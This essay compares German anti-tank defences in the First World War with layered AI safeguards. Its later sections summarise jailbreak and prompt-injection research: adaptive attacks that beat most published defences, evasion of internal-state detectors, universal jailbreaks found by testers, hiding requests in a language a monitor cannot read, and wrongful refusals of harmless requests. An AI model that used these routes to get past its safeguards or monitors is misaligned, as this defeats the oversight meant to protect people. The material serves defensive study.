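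The German army could have noticed the K bullet's weakness quickly, since the infantry at Joye farm had watched it fail. Firearms News dates the need for a stronger cartridge to 1917 and credits the Polte ammunition factory with the design. This time, unlike in April 1917, the army also needed a new rifle and men trained to use it. The British plate and the German rifle each took between eight and eleven months to reach the front, although the plate's time is counted from an order for tanks and the rifle's from the first battle against the new plate. The order to carry more K bullets had taken effect within a fortnight.

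The German command also showed little demand for a better weapon. During 1917 it relied mainly on artillery, and Fuller says it advised infantry facing tanks to do little more than keep calm. That autumn the deep mud of Flanders stopped tanks without any new weapons. The British then broke through at Cambrai with massed tanks on 20 November, but the Germans counter-attacked ten days later and captured many of them, which in Fuller's view removed any anxiety the first attack had caused. In the spring of 1918 the German army was attacking and paid less attention to defence. Fuller also repeats a story he considers credible, that Field Marshal Hindenburg, the German commander-in-chief, visited the German tank centre in February 1918 and said he did not think tanks were any use.

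Ludendorff admitted something similar on 22 July 1918, four days after a French counter-attack with tanks had driven back his troops. He wrote that earlier successes against tanks had led to "a certain contempt for this weapon of warfare", and that the army must now reckon with more dangerous tanks. This is better evidence than Fuller's opinion, because Ludendorff was criticising his own side in an order meant for its use. It fits what had happened after Bullecourt and the counter-attack at Cambrai, when success against the current tanks had made preparing for the next ones seem less urgent.

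The admission came two or three months after the first anti-tank rifles had reached the troops. Somebody in the German army had seen the need early enough to have a cartridge designed and thousands of rifles built while the high command still thought little of tanks. The five stages therefore did not happen strictly in order. The high command's neglect probably harmed the rifles' distribution and the troops' training more than the rifles' design.

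Fuller claims that none of the many captured German orders on anti-tank defence anticipated a better tank than those already in use. Ludendorff's order about "more dangerous tanks" does not clearly contradict Fuller, because it may have meant the tanks his troops had just met. British designers had planned for a stronger bullet than most German soldiers were yet firing, but if Fuller is right, the Germans did not plan for thicker plate in the same way. It may have been luck that the 13.2 mm rifle could also pierce the Mark V, since its cartridge was meant partly for use against aircraft.

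### Whether soldiers fired the anti-tank rifle

Fuller thought the rifle failed at the last stage. He writes that it was slow and conspicuous, and that the German soldier had no training in it, feared its kick, and feared the tanks even more. He doubted whether 1 per cent of the rifles captured in British tank attacks had ever been fired.

His own book makes that figure hard to accept. On 26 August 1918, north of the village of Mory, anti-tank rifle bullets wounded five men in a single tank. On 2 September, when the British broke through a major German line near Arras, the tanks met little opposition except anti-tank rifle fire, which was "especially noticeable" at Villers-les-Cagnicourt. If only 1 per cent of the about 4,600 rifles then at the front had been fired, that would be 46 along the whole Western Front, and it would be surprising if enough of them were in one village to attract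 notice.

Fuller got the two kinds of evidence from different people. He credits the chapter with the 1 per cent estimate to Major F. E. Hotblack, a friend on the Tank Corps staff, while the reports of rifle fire come from a chapter based on the corps diary. The diary's entries concern particular days and places, but the estimate comes with no count of rifles and no explanation of how anyone could tell whether a rifle had been fired. A dirty barrel would show that it had, but a crew might have cleaned their rifle after firing it.

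Captured rifles were also a poor sample. They came from positions that British tanks had overrun, where the crews had often surrendered or run away. A crew that drove off a tank and held its trench kept its rifle, so the British could not inspect it.

The estimate also suited the Tank Corps, because tanks looked more formidable if the enemy was too frightened to fire a weapon that could pierce any British tank. The reports of wounded crews did not support that impression, which is a reason to trust those reports more. Browne (1920) writes in *The Tank in Action* that German orders in the last year of the war were full of warnings about tanks, and that commanders tried to train or cajole their troops into facing them. Browne was also a Tank Corps officer, but such orders do suggest that many soldiers were reluctant.

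After the British victory at Amiens in August 1918, General von Wrisberg made a similar point in public. Speaking for the Minister of War, he told the Reichstag that anti-tank defence was now "more a question of nerve than matériel". His ministry was under criticism over tanks, so he too had a reason to blame the soldiers' nerve and not their equipment. Many anti-tank rifles were probably never fired, but the share could be far from 99 per cent, and nobody appears to have counted.

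## What put most tanks out of action

Bullets, including those from anti-tank rifles, stopped far fewer tanks than shells, bad ground and mechanical trouble did. The clearest figures are for 20 November 1917, the first day of the Battle of Cambrai. According to Judd's short encyclopedia article *Battle of Cambrai* (2019), the British attacked with 324 Mark IVs and had lost 179 by the end of the day.

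| Cause | Tanks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical failure | 71 | 40% |
| Direct hits | 65 | 36% |
| Ditching | 43 | 24% |

A "direct hit" meant a hit by a shell. A tank "ditched" when it stuck in a trench, a shell-hole or soft ground. Fuller counts 378 fighting tanks at Cambrai, and the difference of 54 matches the six reserve tanks in each of the nine battalions.

Bullets do not appear in the table, partly because a bullet that wounded some of the crew might not stop the tank. The armour also kept out most bullets, so tanks lasted long enough for something else to stop them.

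The figures are still strong evidence against claim (a), that protection usually falls to a stronger form of the attack it was built to stop. Mechanical failure was not an attack, and the 65 direct hits came from shells, which the armour was never meant to keep out. The K bullet pierced tanks at Bullecourt and near Rœux in April 1917, but over the whole war the Germans mostly relied on methods the armour was not designed to stop, much as someone refused by a guarded AI model may turn to an unguarded one.

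### Losses in 1916 and 1918

Breakdowns and ditching accounted for an even larger share of the tanks put out of action in the first tank attack, on 15 September 1916. Of 49 tanks, 17 ditched or broke down before they reached their starting points. Another nine broke down after setting off and five more ditched, for a total of 31. Shells temporarily disabled ten. Hill argues that many of the breakdowns on the Somme were predictable because the machines had already exceeded their design life.

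The Battle of Amiens, in August 1918, is harder to interpret. The number of tanks in action fell by almost two-thirds overnight and kept falling:

| Date | Tanks in action | Losses to enemy fire |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August | 415 | most of the 100 put out of action |
| 9 August | 145 | 39 |
| 10 August | 67 | 30 |
| 11 August | 38 | no figure |

The first three rows are from Fuller. The last is from *Tanks in the ‘Hundred Days’ 1918* (Blaber, 2015), which is based on Tank Corps records and gives 430 for the opening day.

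These are the numbers of tanks that fought, so the fall is not the number destroyed. Subtracting the 100 disabled on 8 August leaves 315 of that day's tanks, but only 145 fought on the 9th. Fuller blames the exhaustion of the crews, who had advanced up to seven and a half miles in the heat. The Mark V also drew exhaust fumes into the crew's compartment. According to Blaber, a crew could generally fight for about eight hours and then needed 48 hours' rest. Other tanks had broken down or run out of petrol.

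Tank Corps reports give 687 tanks engaged at Amiens and 193 "knocked out". The 687 is close to the sum of the daily totals, so it must include each tank once for every day it fought. The corps also handed over 480 tanks for salvage, more than started on 8 August, so that figure may include supply tanks or some tanks counted twice.

Salvage often led to repair. One tank was knocked out by gunfire, recovered, repaired and returned to its battalion three times in five weeks. Of 582 tanks handed over between 8 August and 27 September, the official history lists only 14 as beyond repair. That figure is a little misleading, because the workshops were short of spare parts and could not keep up. From September into November, more than 700 British tanks were unfit to fight, over twice as many as were fit.

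The most useful figures on the causes of tank losses in 1918 are French. Fasse reports that the French sent 480 tanks into action between 28 August and 17 September. Of these, 215 could not leave the battlefield under their own power, including 60 disabled by German artillery. Artillery therefore caused 28% of the losses, somewhat less than at Cambrai. The other 155 tanks cannot all have broken down, since that number would also include tanks that got stuck in ditches or were disabled by mines or other weapons.

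A smaller British attack on 17 October had a similar result. At least 22 of 74 tanks dropped out, mostly because they got stuck or broke down, and shells accounted for only six. But the proportions changed greatly from day to day. On 27 September, German fire stopped 11 of 26 tanks in one battalion, and two days later 32 of the 56 tanks in the 5th Tank Brigade received direct hits.

### Field guns

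In his notes of February 1916, seven months before any tank fought, Swinton listed howitzers, field guns and mines as dangers and thought guns were the most likely to stop a tank. He therefore wanted the British artillery to concentrate on the German guns and leave the machine-guns and barbed wire to the tanks. He also suggested hiding the attack in smoke. In the passages that Fuller prints, Swinton warns of canals, rivers and woods but not of breakdowns, the largest single cause of loss at Cambrai.

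The crew of the usual German field gun, which had a calibre of 77 mm, could fire at a tank indirectly or directly. In indirect fire, the gunners could not see the tank and aimed from a map or an observer's instructions. This worked badly against moving targets. At its average speed of 2 mph, a Mark IV travelled its own length in nine seconds, so a shell aimed at its last reported position would probably miss. Fuller says that indirect fire did little except to tanks that had already broken down. In direct fire, the gunners could see the tank and correct their aim after each shot. The British army later concluded, in a document that Andrew quotes, that most of the tanks the Germans knocked out fell to "77mm field guns fired point blank and manned by resolute crews".

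The best-known case was at Flesquières, a village on a ridge in the middle of the Cambrai battlefield. The tanks got well ahead of the 51st Division's infantry. As the tanks came over the crest, German field guns opened fire at short range and disabled many of them. The infantry were too far back to shoot the gunners, and once the tanks were gone, German machine-gunners in the ruined houses held up the attack until nightfall.

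Infantry could greatly reduce tank losses by shooting the enemy's gunners. Near Framerville on 9 August 1918, riflemen kept close to 13 tanks and picked off the German gunners, who hit only one tank. The next day, 43 tanks of another brigade attacked in daylight without smoke, and 23 received direct hits. The two actions differed in other ways, but Fuller credits the riflemen for the low losses at Framerville.

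A single shell, even from a howitzer, did not always stop a tank. At Lateau Wood, on the first day of Cambrai, a 5.9-inch howitzer tore most of one sponson off an approaching tank. The tank kept going and crushed the howitzer before the gunners could reload.

The British never tried to make their heavy tanks shellproof. The Mark V's extra 2 mm of plate helped against bullets but could not stop a field gun's shell. The army relied on surprise, smoke, and closer cooperation with infantry and artillery. Some of these measures came late. Hill cites an October 1918 report on unsuccessful trials of a smoke shell for the tanks' six-pounder guns. A specification for better equipment to make smoke from a tank's exhaust followed on 8 November, three days before the armistice.

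### Bunched charges

German infantry without a gun could attack a tank with a bunched charge, usually four grenade heads round a central grenade that set them off. According to Andrew, the bundle held 1.4 kg of explosive. A larger version with six extra heads held about 2.1 kg. The metal casings and wooden handle added more weight, so nobody could throw the bundle far. Each platoon gave the job to the two best grenade-throwers in every nine.

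The thrower usually aimed for the roof, where even the Mark V had only about 8 mm of armour. The tracks were another weak point. By Andrew's account, a British mortar bomb with 1 kg of explosive could break the track of a British tank, so a bunched charge could do the same if it landed in the right place.

Throwers had height and cover in a village. On 23 November 1917, 23 tanks entered Fontaine-Notre-Dame, near Cambrai, ahead of their infantry. German soldiers dropped bombs from the top floors onto the tanks' roofs while others fired at the tanks. The British infantry were too exhausted to take the houses, and the tanks that could still move withdrew at about seven in the evening. Fuller does not distinguish bunched charges from ordinary grenades or say how many tanks they stopped. Andrew mentions explosive charges at Fontaine but also gives no count.

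The British planned for grenades before the Germans had any method of fighting tanks. In 1916 some Mark Is carried a sloping frame of wood and wire netting above the roof so that grenades would roll off. Later marks did not have the frame. Infantry close to the tank gave better protection, because they could clear the trenches and houses from which men threw grenades.

### Mines

The Germans buried artillery shells as improvised mines and also made a purpose-built mine, the Flachmine 17. This shallow wooden box, about 25 cm long, exploded under the weight of a tank or when a soldier set it off from a distance. Fuller says the German army put a great deal of effort and explosive into mines in 1918 but ran out of time to lay minefields big enough to have much effect.

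An old British minefield did more damage. On 29 September 1918, tanks supporting an American division drove into it near Gillemont Farm. Expecting German tanks, British troops had made the mines that February from mortar bombs that each held 5.6 kg of explosive. Andrew says that eight tanks were lost there. Fasse puts the loss at 24 of the 34 tanks in an American battalion, but warns that the numbers vary widely. He also cites the battalion's report, which attributes some losses to mines and many casualties to German artillery in the fighting that followed. The 24 therefore probably include tanks stopped by shells, and eight is the better estimate for the mines alone.

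### Wide trenches and mud

A Mark IV could cross a gap of 10 feet. The Mark I could cross 11 feet 6 inches, because its trailing wheels held up the back. Some trenches in the Hindenburg Line, which the British had to cross at Cambrai, were more than 12 feet wide.

The Tank Corps solved this with brushwood. Its workshops chained about 75 ordinary bundles into one roll, 4½ feet thick and 10 feet long, which the tank carried on its nose. The crew could release it into a trench from inside and drive across on top of it. Each tank had room for only one roll and could not easily pick it up again, so the tanks worked in groups of three:

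1. The lead tank stopped short of the front trench, turned left and fired into it.
2. Another tank dropped its roll into the trench, crossed, and turned left to clear the far side.
3. The last tank crossed on the same roll, drove on to the next trench and dropped its own roll there.
4. The lead tank then followed over both rolls, with its own still available for a later trench.

In 1918 the British also built the Mark V star, which was 6 feet longer than the Mark V and could cross a 14-foot trench without brushwood. It was slower, about 4 tons heavier, and harder to turn because more of its track touched the ground.

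Mud had no such simple solution. Fuller calls it the real anti-tank defence before Cambrai, and British guns had created much of it by breaking up the ground before each attack. In the smaller tank attacks between 25 September and 14 November 1916, 18 of 21 tanks stuck. But two that ditched in the German front line on 14 November kept firing at a strongpoint until its garrison surrendered, and their crews helped round up 400 prisoners.

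The Mark IV had detachable grips for its tracks and an unditching beam, a heavy bar wider than the tank. The crew chained the beam to both tracks, which dragged it underneath so that the tank could pull itself out. Someone had to climb out of a Mark IV to attach the beam, possibly under fire, but a Mark V's crew could attach it from the rear cab. At Cambrai the army avoided much of the problem of tanks getting stuck by choosing lightly shelled ground and attacking without a preliminary bombardment.

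A defender who widens a trench to trap tanks bypasses their armour, but a tank stuck in mud churned up by its own side's shells has not been attacked. Judd's 43 ditched tanks probably include losses from both causes, so German action may account for somewhat more than the 36% of losses at Cambrai that came from direct hits.

### Why the field gun took so long to become the main defence

German gunners could hit tanks from the beginning. On 15 September 1916, a tank near Gueudecourt destroyed a 77 mm gun before a shell set the tank on fire. In April 1917, German artillery at Bullecourt had orders to fire at any tank in sight. But Fuller says the German army as a whole did not treat direct fire from field guns as its best defence against tanks until the summer of 1918.

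During 1917 the German army relied mainly on indirect fire, which it called "distant defence". It also placed special anti-tank guns in concrete shelters, on average two for each division's stretch of front. These guns knocked out a few tanks, but the long British bombardments usually destroyed the guns before the attack. Andrew describes about 50 more batteries of 77 mm guns, which had low mountings and fired a hardened, pointed shell. The army had probably withdrawn these batteries by the end of 1917.

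Ludendorff gave his reasons for withdrawing such guns shortly before Cambrai. The army had created the batteries when it had field guns to spare, but the fighting in Flanders had used up the surplus. He thought the guns were too easily buried or overrun, though not ineffective, and he expected ordinary artillery and machine-guns to manage without them. Fuller blames the delay on a lack of foresight and imagination. Ludendorff's explanation is more convincing for 1917, since a gun placed forward to wait for tanks could do less of the artillery's other work and might not survive until the tanks came.

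It is less convincing after Cambrai, where ordinary field guns had done so well at Flesquières. The British commander's dispatch credited a German battery there, served by an officer, with putting a considerable number of tanks out of action. According to Fuller, the German command instead praised the infantry who had held Fontaine. The counter-attack at Cambrai and the spring offensive of 1918 then made the lesson of Flesquières seem less urgent. Campbell (2016), in the Canadian staff-college paper *Combined Arms Tactics in the Great War Based on New Technologies*, traces this lack of concern to Arras in April 1917, where the tanks were so few and ineffective that Ludendorff came to see the tank as a peripheral weapon.

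The Allied attacks of July and August 1918 led the German army to change how it used guns against tanks. It placed a few well forward, with orders not to fire until tanks appeared. Others waited in reserve to gallop up and engage any tank that broke through, and Fuller considers these reserve guns the backbone of the defence. All remaining batteries, including howitzers, had to take positions that allowed direct fire at tanks. The army at first thought the best range was over 1,000 yards, but gradually reduced this to about 500. Guns on motor vehicles could also move quickly to meet an attack, and one motorised anti-aircraft unit probably hit seven tanks on 8 August.

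British records suggest that the new methods worked. Blaber finds that the Germans knocked out about 25% of the tanks engaged in August and hit around 40% in September. This gives some support to claim (c), that the side answering last gains an advantage for a while, but the guns may not fully explain these figures. By then the British were sending tanks forward in small groups, often beside infantry who had never trained with them, and Elles thought that a few tanks together were easier to hit than many. On 21 September, for example, only eight of a battalion's 11 tanks reached the starting point, and the Germans knocked out six of them. The British had also stopped opening their attacks with the long bombardments that had destroyed so many forward guns in 1917.

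Meanwhile, the Germans were running out of guns. By Fasse's figures, they lost about 6,600 between July and November 1918, roughly a third of what they had in July.

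## How AI safeguards have been broken and strengthened

Shells stopped far more tanks than armour-piercing bullets did, which commanders learned by counting losses after battles. The evidence on AI safeguards comes mostly from tests in which people try to get past a safeguard and report how often they succeeded or how long they needed. The Mark IV tank replaced the Mark I, but AI developers kept refusal training when they added instructions, classifiers and account monitoring, so each new layer has to make up for weaknesses in the older ones.

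### Refusal training

A model trained only to follow instructions will follow dangerous ones too. Refusal training is meant to prevent this by giving the model examples of requests it should decline.

Attacks on this layer commonly fall into two types, summarised in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). "Competing objectives" attacks set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. "Mismatched generalization" attacks put a request in a form that is familiar from the model's general training but rare in its safety training. Training on more examples of refusals helps against the second type only if the developer thinks of the forms in advance.

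Refusal training can also make a model turn away harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models, gives figures for this trade-off in biology. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three, responded safely to 94.3% of the most dangerous test requests, compared with 95.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But it wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests, while GPT-5.5 refused 8.3%. This trade-off may be sensible if other layers of safeguards catch the extra failures, but the figures don't include the effect of those layers.

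The next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of hacking requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods and says that the improvement extends to longer tasks. A developer's tests of its own models are good evidence that the newer one resists the same attacks better, but weaker evidence that it would resist someone who studies the new model and adapts the attack.

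### Added instructions

A developer can also add instructions to the conversation, for example telling the model which text to trust. This is quick and cheap because it requires no retraining. The earliest such instructions, from around the time of GPT-3.5, were short commands, and users soon learned to override them with commands of their own.

Many later versions deal with prompt injection, in which an outsider plants commands in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for an innocent user. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who is trying to get forbidden help.

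Two of these defences are Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads it last. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) first tested both against the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time. After the attacks were revised to suit each defence, the success rate rose above 95% for both. Human testers found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

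Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in the types of attack that worked with and without these instructions. The instructions had blocked particular wordings but left the underlying weakness in place.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences. In the designers' own tests, attacks on most of these defences had almost never succeeded. Designers often test with a fixed list of prompts that worked on some earlier model, so they can miss new attacks. Makers of tank armour ran a similar risk, because they could not test against the 13.2 mm rifle until the Germans had built it.

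For each defence, the researchers chose whichever of their methods seemed most likely to beat it. The automated methods used the result of each attempt to improve the next. More than 500 people also competed online to break some of the defences. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand, because a prompt can fool an automatic grader as well as a safeguard.

| Kind of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attacks |
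|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Separate detectors | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
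| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | every trial |

Hidden checks depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know, such as a secret phrase the model must repeat. MELON, one such check, still failed about three times in four against attackers who knew nothing about it.

These results are very strong evidence against trusting fixed tests, but more limited evidence about jailbreaks. The researchers tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and the other ten defences against prompt injection. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% does not prove it is better than the others. They also mostly tested each defence by itself, whereas a large developer combines several.

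Another limitation is that Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence would hold at all. A later experiment suggests that attackers often need much less. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 defence set-ups for AI agents that operate websites. The attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its internal parameters, and could revise an attack for at most ten rounds. The attacks still succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

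Human testers did better than the automated search. In a selection of scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the testers in all of them. But the human figure counts a scenario as broken if any one of several hundred people broke it, so it measures what a crowd can do rather than a typical attacker's chances.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

Refusal training and added instructions are both vulnerable because they rely on the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. A separate classifier can block a harmful answer even if the model fails to refuse. This works best if the classifier and the model make different mistakes, so OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

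Some evidence suggests that the separation helps. In tests for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), experts who kept trying could get the model itself to give forbidden biological help, but the classifier identified the most serious of these jailbreaks. However, Nasr and colleagues' attacks got past the model and the detector together, even against several detectors combined. The detectors whose design is public were small language models, though, and probably much weaker than the systems around a leading hosted model.

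Some detectors examine the calculations inside the model instead of its words. One of these, HiddenDetect, compares the model's internal state with the pattern that usually comes before a refusal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. They measured the share of attempts that both jailbreak the model and escape the detector:

evasion rate = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate)

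On the open-weight model Llama 2, the attack success rate was 0.81 and the evasion rate 0.78, so HiddenDetect caught only about 4% of the attacks. On another model, Vicuna, it caught almost none.

The same researchers then built a detector that follows a prompt through the model's layers. A harmless prompt tends to stay close to other harmless prompts throughout, while a jailbreak starts close to harmful requests and later moves towards harmless ones. The detector still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna. This is the best result here for a single defence under adaptive attack, but it needs confirmation because the researchers tested their own design on small, old models. Outsiders free to choose their methods might break it, as Nasr and colleagues broke the others.

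Even if a safeguard reliably blocked 85% of attempts, someone who made ten independent attempts would get through at least once about 80% of the time. A machine gun firing K bullets had the same advantage over a rifleman, because it fired many more rounds.

Classifiers also need to let harmless requests through, including those that only sound dangerous. A shopkeeper, for example, might ask about common shoplifting methods to prevent them. With its threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, the new detector caught 95% of ordinary jailbreaks on Llama 2 and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

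For GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller version, Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal calculations as it writes. If one finds a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier also flags conversations about biology or hacking and passes them to a slower model that compares each answer with OpenAI's rules. On a deliberately difficult test set, the combined system caught 94.8% of the biological cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

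OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip, or about 80 years. The best jailbreak it found barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10% of the tasks using the jailbreak, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. That last result covers only this jailbreak, which OpenAI knew about when it made the changes.

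Anthropic has used classifiers to limit what a suspicious user can gain. When the classifiers detect a hacking request to Claude Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of the same model. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

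Test results for one model version may not hold for the next. OpenAI trains its internal classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ, so GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each need their own tests.

### Monitoring across sessions

A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss a person who spreads a harmful project over many, so OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations. When an account passes a set level of risk, OpenAI may review, restrict or ban it.

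This layer makes repeated attempts riskier. If a detector catches 85% of attacks, an attacker would set off between five and six alarms on average before one attempt gets through. A gunner lost almost nothing when a bullet failed to pierce a tank, but an attacker who sets off several alarms may lose their account. According to OpenAI, serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. Someone who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would probably be stopped long before finishing, which is why the company worries most about universal jailbreaks.

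OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool" and runs separate programmes that give verified security professionals wider access. A banned user may also come back under another name. Attack success rates are a poor measure of account enforcement, because they usually count attempts regardless of whether the attacker would still have an account.

### How long experts needed to break whole systems

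The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests the safeguard layers of hosted models together. It had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems by December 2025. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. Once jailbroken, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have.

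| Model | Forbidden requests | Expert work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | 98% success |
| Unnamed model, six months later | Biological | over 7 hours | 89% success |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours | worked on every request OpenAI supplied |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Hacking | often a matter of hours | found in every round of testing |

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is about fortyfold, but that probably overstates how much stronger the safeguards became. The testers broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the time spent inventing it. For the later model, they had to invent their own attack. That is still progress, because an attacker could no longer look up an attack that worked.

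All these times are in working hours, so seven hours of work could fit into a day or be spread over several weeks. The six months is the gap between the releases of two models, not the time anyone took to break or repair either of them. Neither figure is directly comparable to the 57 calendar days from Bullecourt to Messines.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies calls the time taken to break a safeguard "a pretty rough metric". He says his team at UK AISI also developed more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders improved. A more skilled team should break the same safeguard faster, so the hours may understate how much stronger the safeguards became.

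Access to a developer's systems also makes testers faster. For tests of its biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some protections, and a view of the safety monitor's reasoning. It also switched off some safeguards and account enforcement so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately. An outsider would have none of these advantages, and UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. Automation may further reduce the human work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

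Resistance also varied widely between systems and between kinds of request. Of two recent models from different companies, one took about 30 minutes to break and the other five hours for the same kind of biological request. On a single model, testers needed five hours for biological requests but only ten minutes for another kind of misuse. Davies attributes such gaps to how much effort companies put into each defence. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. In a public competition, capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

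GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 also show how hard it is to confirm a repair. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI broke them, but UK AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI supplied was misconfigured. GPT-5.6 went through several rounds of attack and repair. In each round, UK AISI found new universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, which appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to close the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

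This counts against claim (c), that the side that responded last holds the advantage for a while. Each repair may have stopped the attack it was meant to stop, but it gave little lasting protection against expert testers with inside information. The repairs may have hindered ordinary attackers much more.

### Piercing and going round

The written requirement of 1915 determined which attacks on tanks counted as piercing the armour and which as going round it. Refusal training has a much broader aim, since developers want the model to decline a dangerous request however someone phrases it.

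Attacks through mismatched generalization, which put a request in an unfamiliar form, are hard to classify. They pierce the safeguard if it is judged by the developer's aim, but go round it if it is judged by the examples used in training. Judging by the aim would make almost every jailbreak a case of piercing, and claim (a), that protections usually fall to stronger forms of the attacks they were built to stop, would be true almost by definition. Judging by the training examples would make almost every new jailbreak a case of going round. The developer's own statement of what a safeguard covers is a better test, because it comes closest to the written requirement for the tank.

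| Way past the safeguard | Type |
|---|---|
| Adaptive attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers | Piercing |
| Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Piercing |
| Using a less protected company's model | Going round |
| A harmful link whose destination a screenshot does not show | Going round, if the detector sees only screenshots |
| A conversation in a language the monitor cannot follow | Unclear |
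| Harmful work presented as defensive work | Unclear |

The screenshot case comes from tests of web agents by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues. A detector that sees only the picture of a page cannot tell where a link goes. One that also reads the page's code can, but the same attack still defeats it.

An attacker can get a harmful request past a monitor by writing it in a language the monitor cannot read. UK AISI mentions this problem as a reason why a more capable model can be easier to attack. The attack seems closer to going around armour than piercing it, because the language hides the request without making it more persuasive. The case for calling it piercing is that the monitor is meant to catch harmful conversations in general.

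Requests that look defensive are even harder to classify, because the developer deliberately permits many of them. The June 2026 jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 is an example if thezvi is right, in *GPT-5.6*, that it worked through requests for defensive work. The jailbreak pierced the safeguard if the answers gave attackers help that the safeguard was meant to withhold, but went round it if Anthropic had chosen to allow such answers.

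Attackers cannot always get around a safeguard by asking for a kind of help it doesn't cover. A model that readily assists with fraud is no use to a person who wants help with a biological weapon. This differs from tank warfare, where a shell could destroy the same tank that a bullet had failed to stop.

Most of the failures in these tests were piercing, whereas most tanks were lost in other ways. The testers' task largely explains the difference. UK AISI's experts had to break a particular system, and switching to another company's model would not have counted. Someone who knew only about the British trials of captured anti-tank rifles, and not about the battlefield losses, might likewise have thought the rifle was the greatest threat to tanks.

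The AI equivalent of the loss figures would be a count of real misuse cases, sorted by whether the person defeated a safeguard or avoided it. UK AISI's times give some idea of what such a count might show. Someone who wanted only the answer could spend five hours on a well-defended model, 30 minutes on another company's model, or about 20 minutes on an open-weight one. The obvious choice would be to avoid the well-defended model, unless it was the only one capable enough to help.

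## Repairing a deployed model centrally: the Claude Fable 5 case

A developer can repair a hosted model's safeguards without asking users to do anything, because their requests pass through the developer's servers. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government forced the model offline before the repair was in use, so the known dates reflect the length of a legal dispute more than the time the repair took.

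### From a report to a repair

The developer first has to learn that a jailbreak exists, whether from an outside researcher, a customer or its own monitoring. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says it does this to study and counter jailbreaks.

Staff then try to reproduce the jailbreak and work out what an attacker would gain from it, for example by giving the same task to weaker models. If those models do just as well, the jailbreak adds little to what anyone could already do. This assessment affects how urgent a repair is and whether it is worth making.

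The developer can retrain the model or only its classifiers. Retraining a classifier is the smaller job and doesn't change the model's other abilities. Anthropic generates training examples for its classifiers from a written set of rules called a constitution. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company can therefore update a safeguard for a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples. The training data also include many harmless requests, to keep false positives down.

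Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such revision. Staff rewrote the rules, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still caught dangerous requests and let more harmless ones through. Both checks are needed, because a classifier that blocked every request would pass the first but be useless.

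Finally, the developer replaces the old version with the new one for everyone at once. Better tank armour reached the front only on new tanks, so crews at Bullecourt were still using Mark Is and Mark IIs after factories had begun building the Mark IV. Fable 5 also came back in stages, first on Anthropic's own services and later on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no customer used the old classifier in the meantime.

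### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

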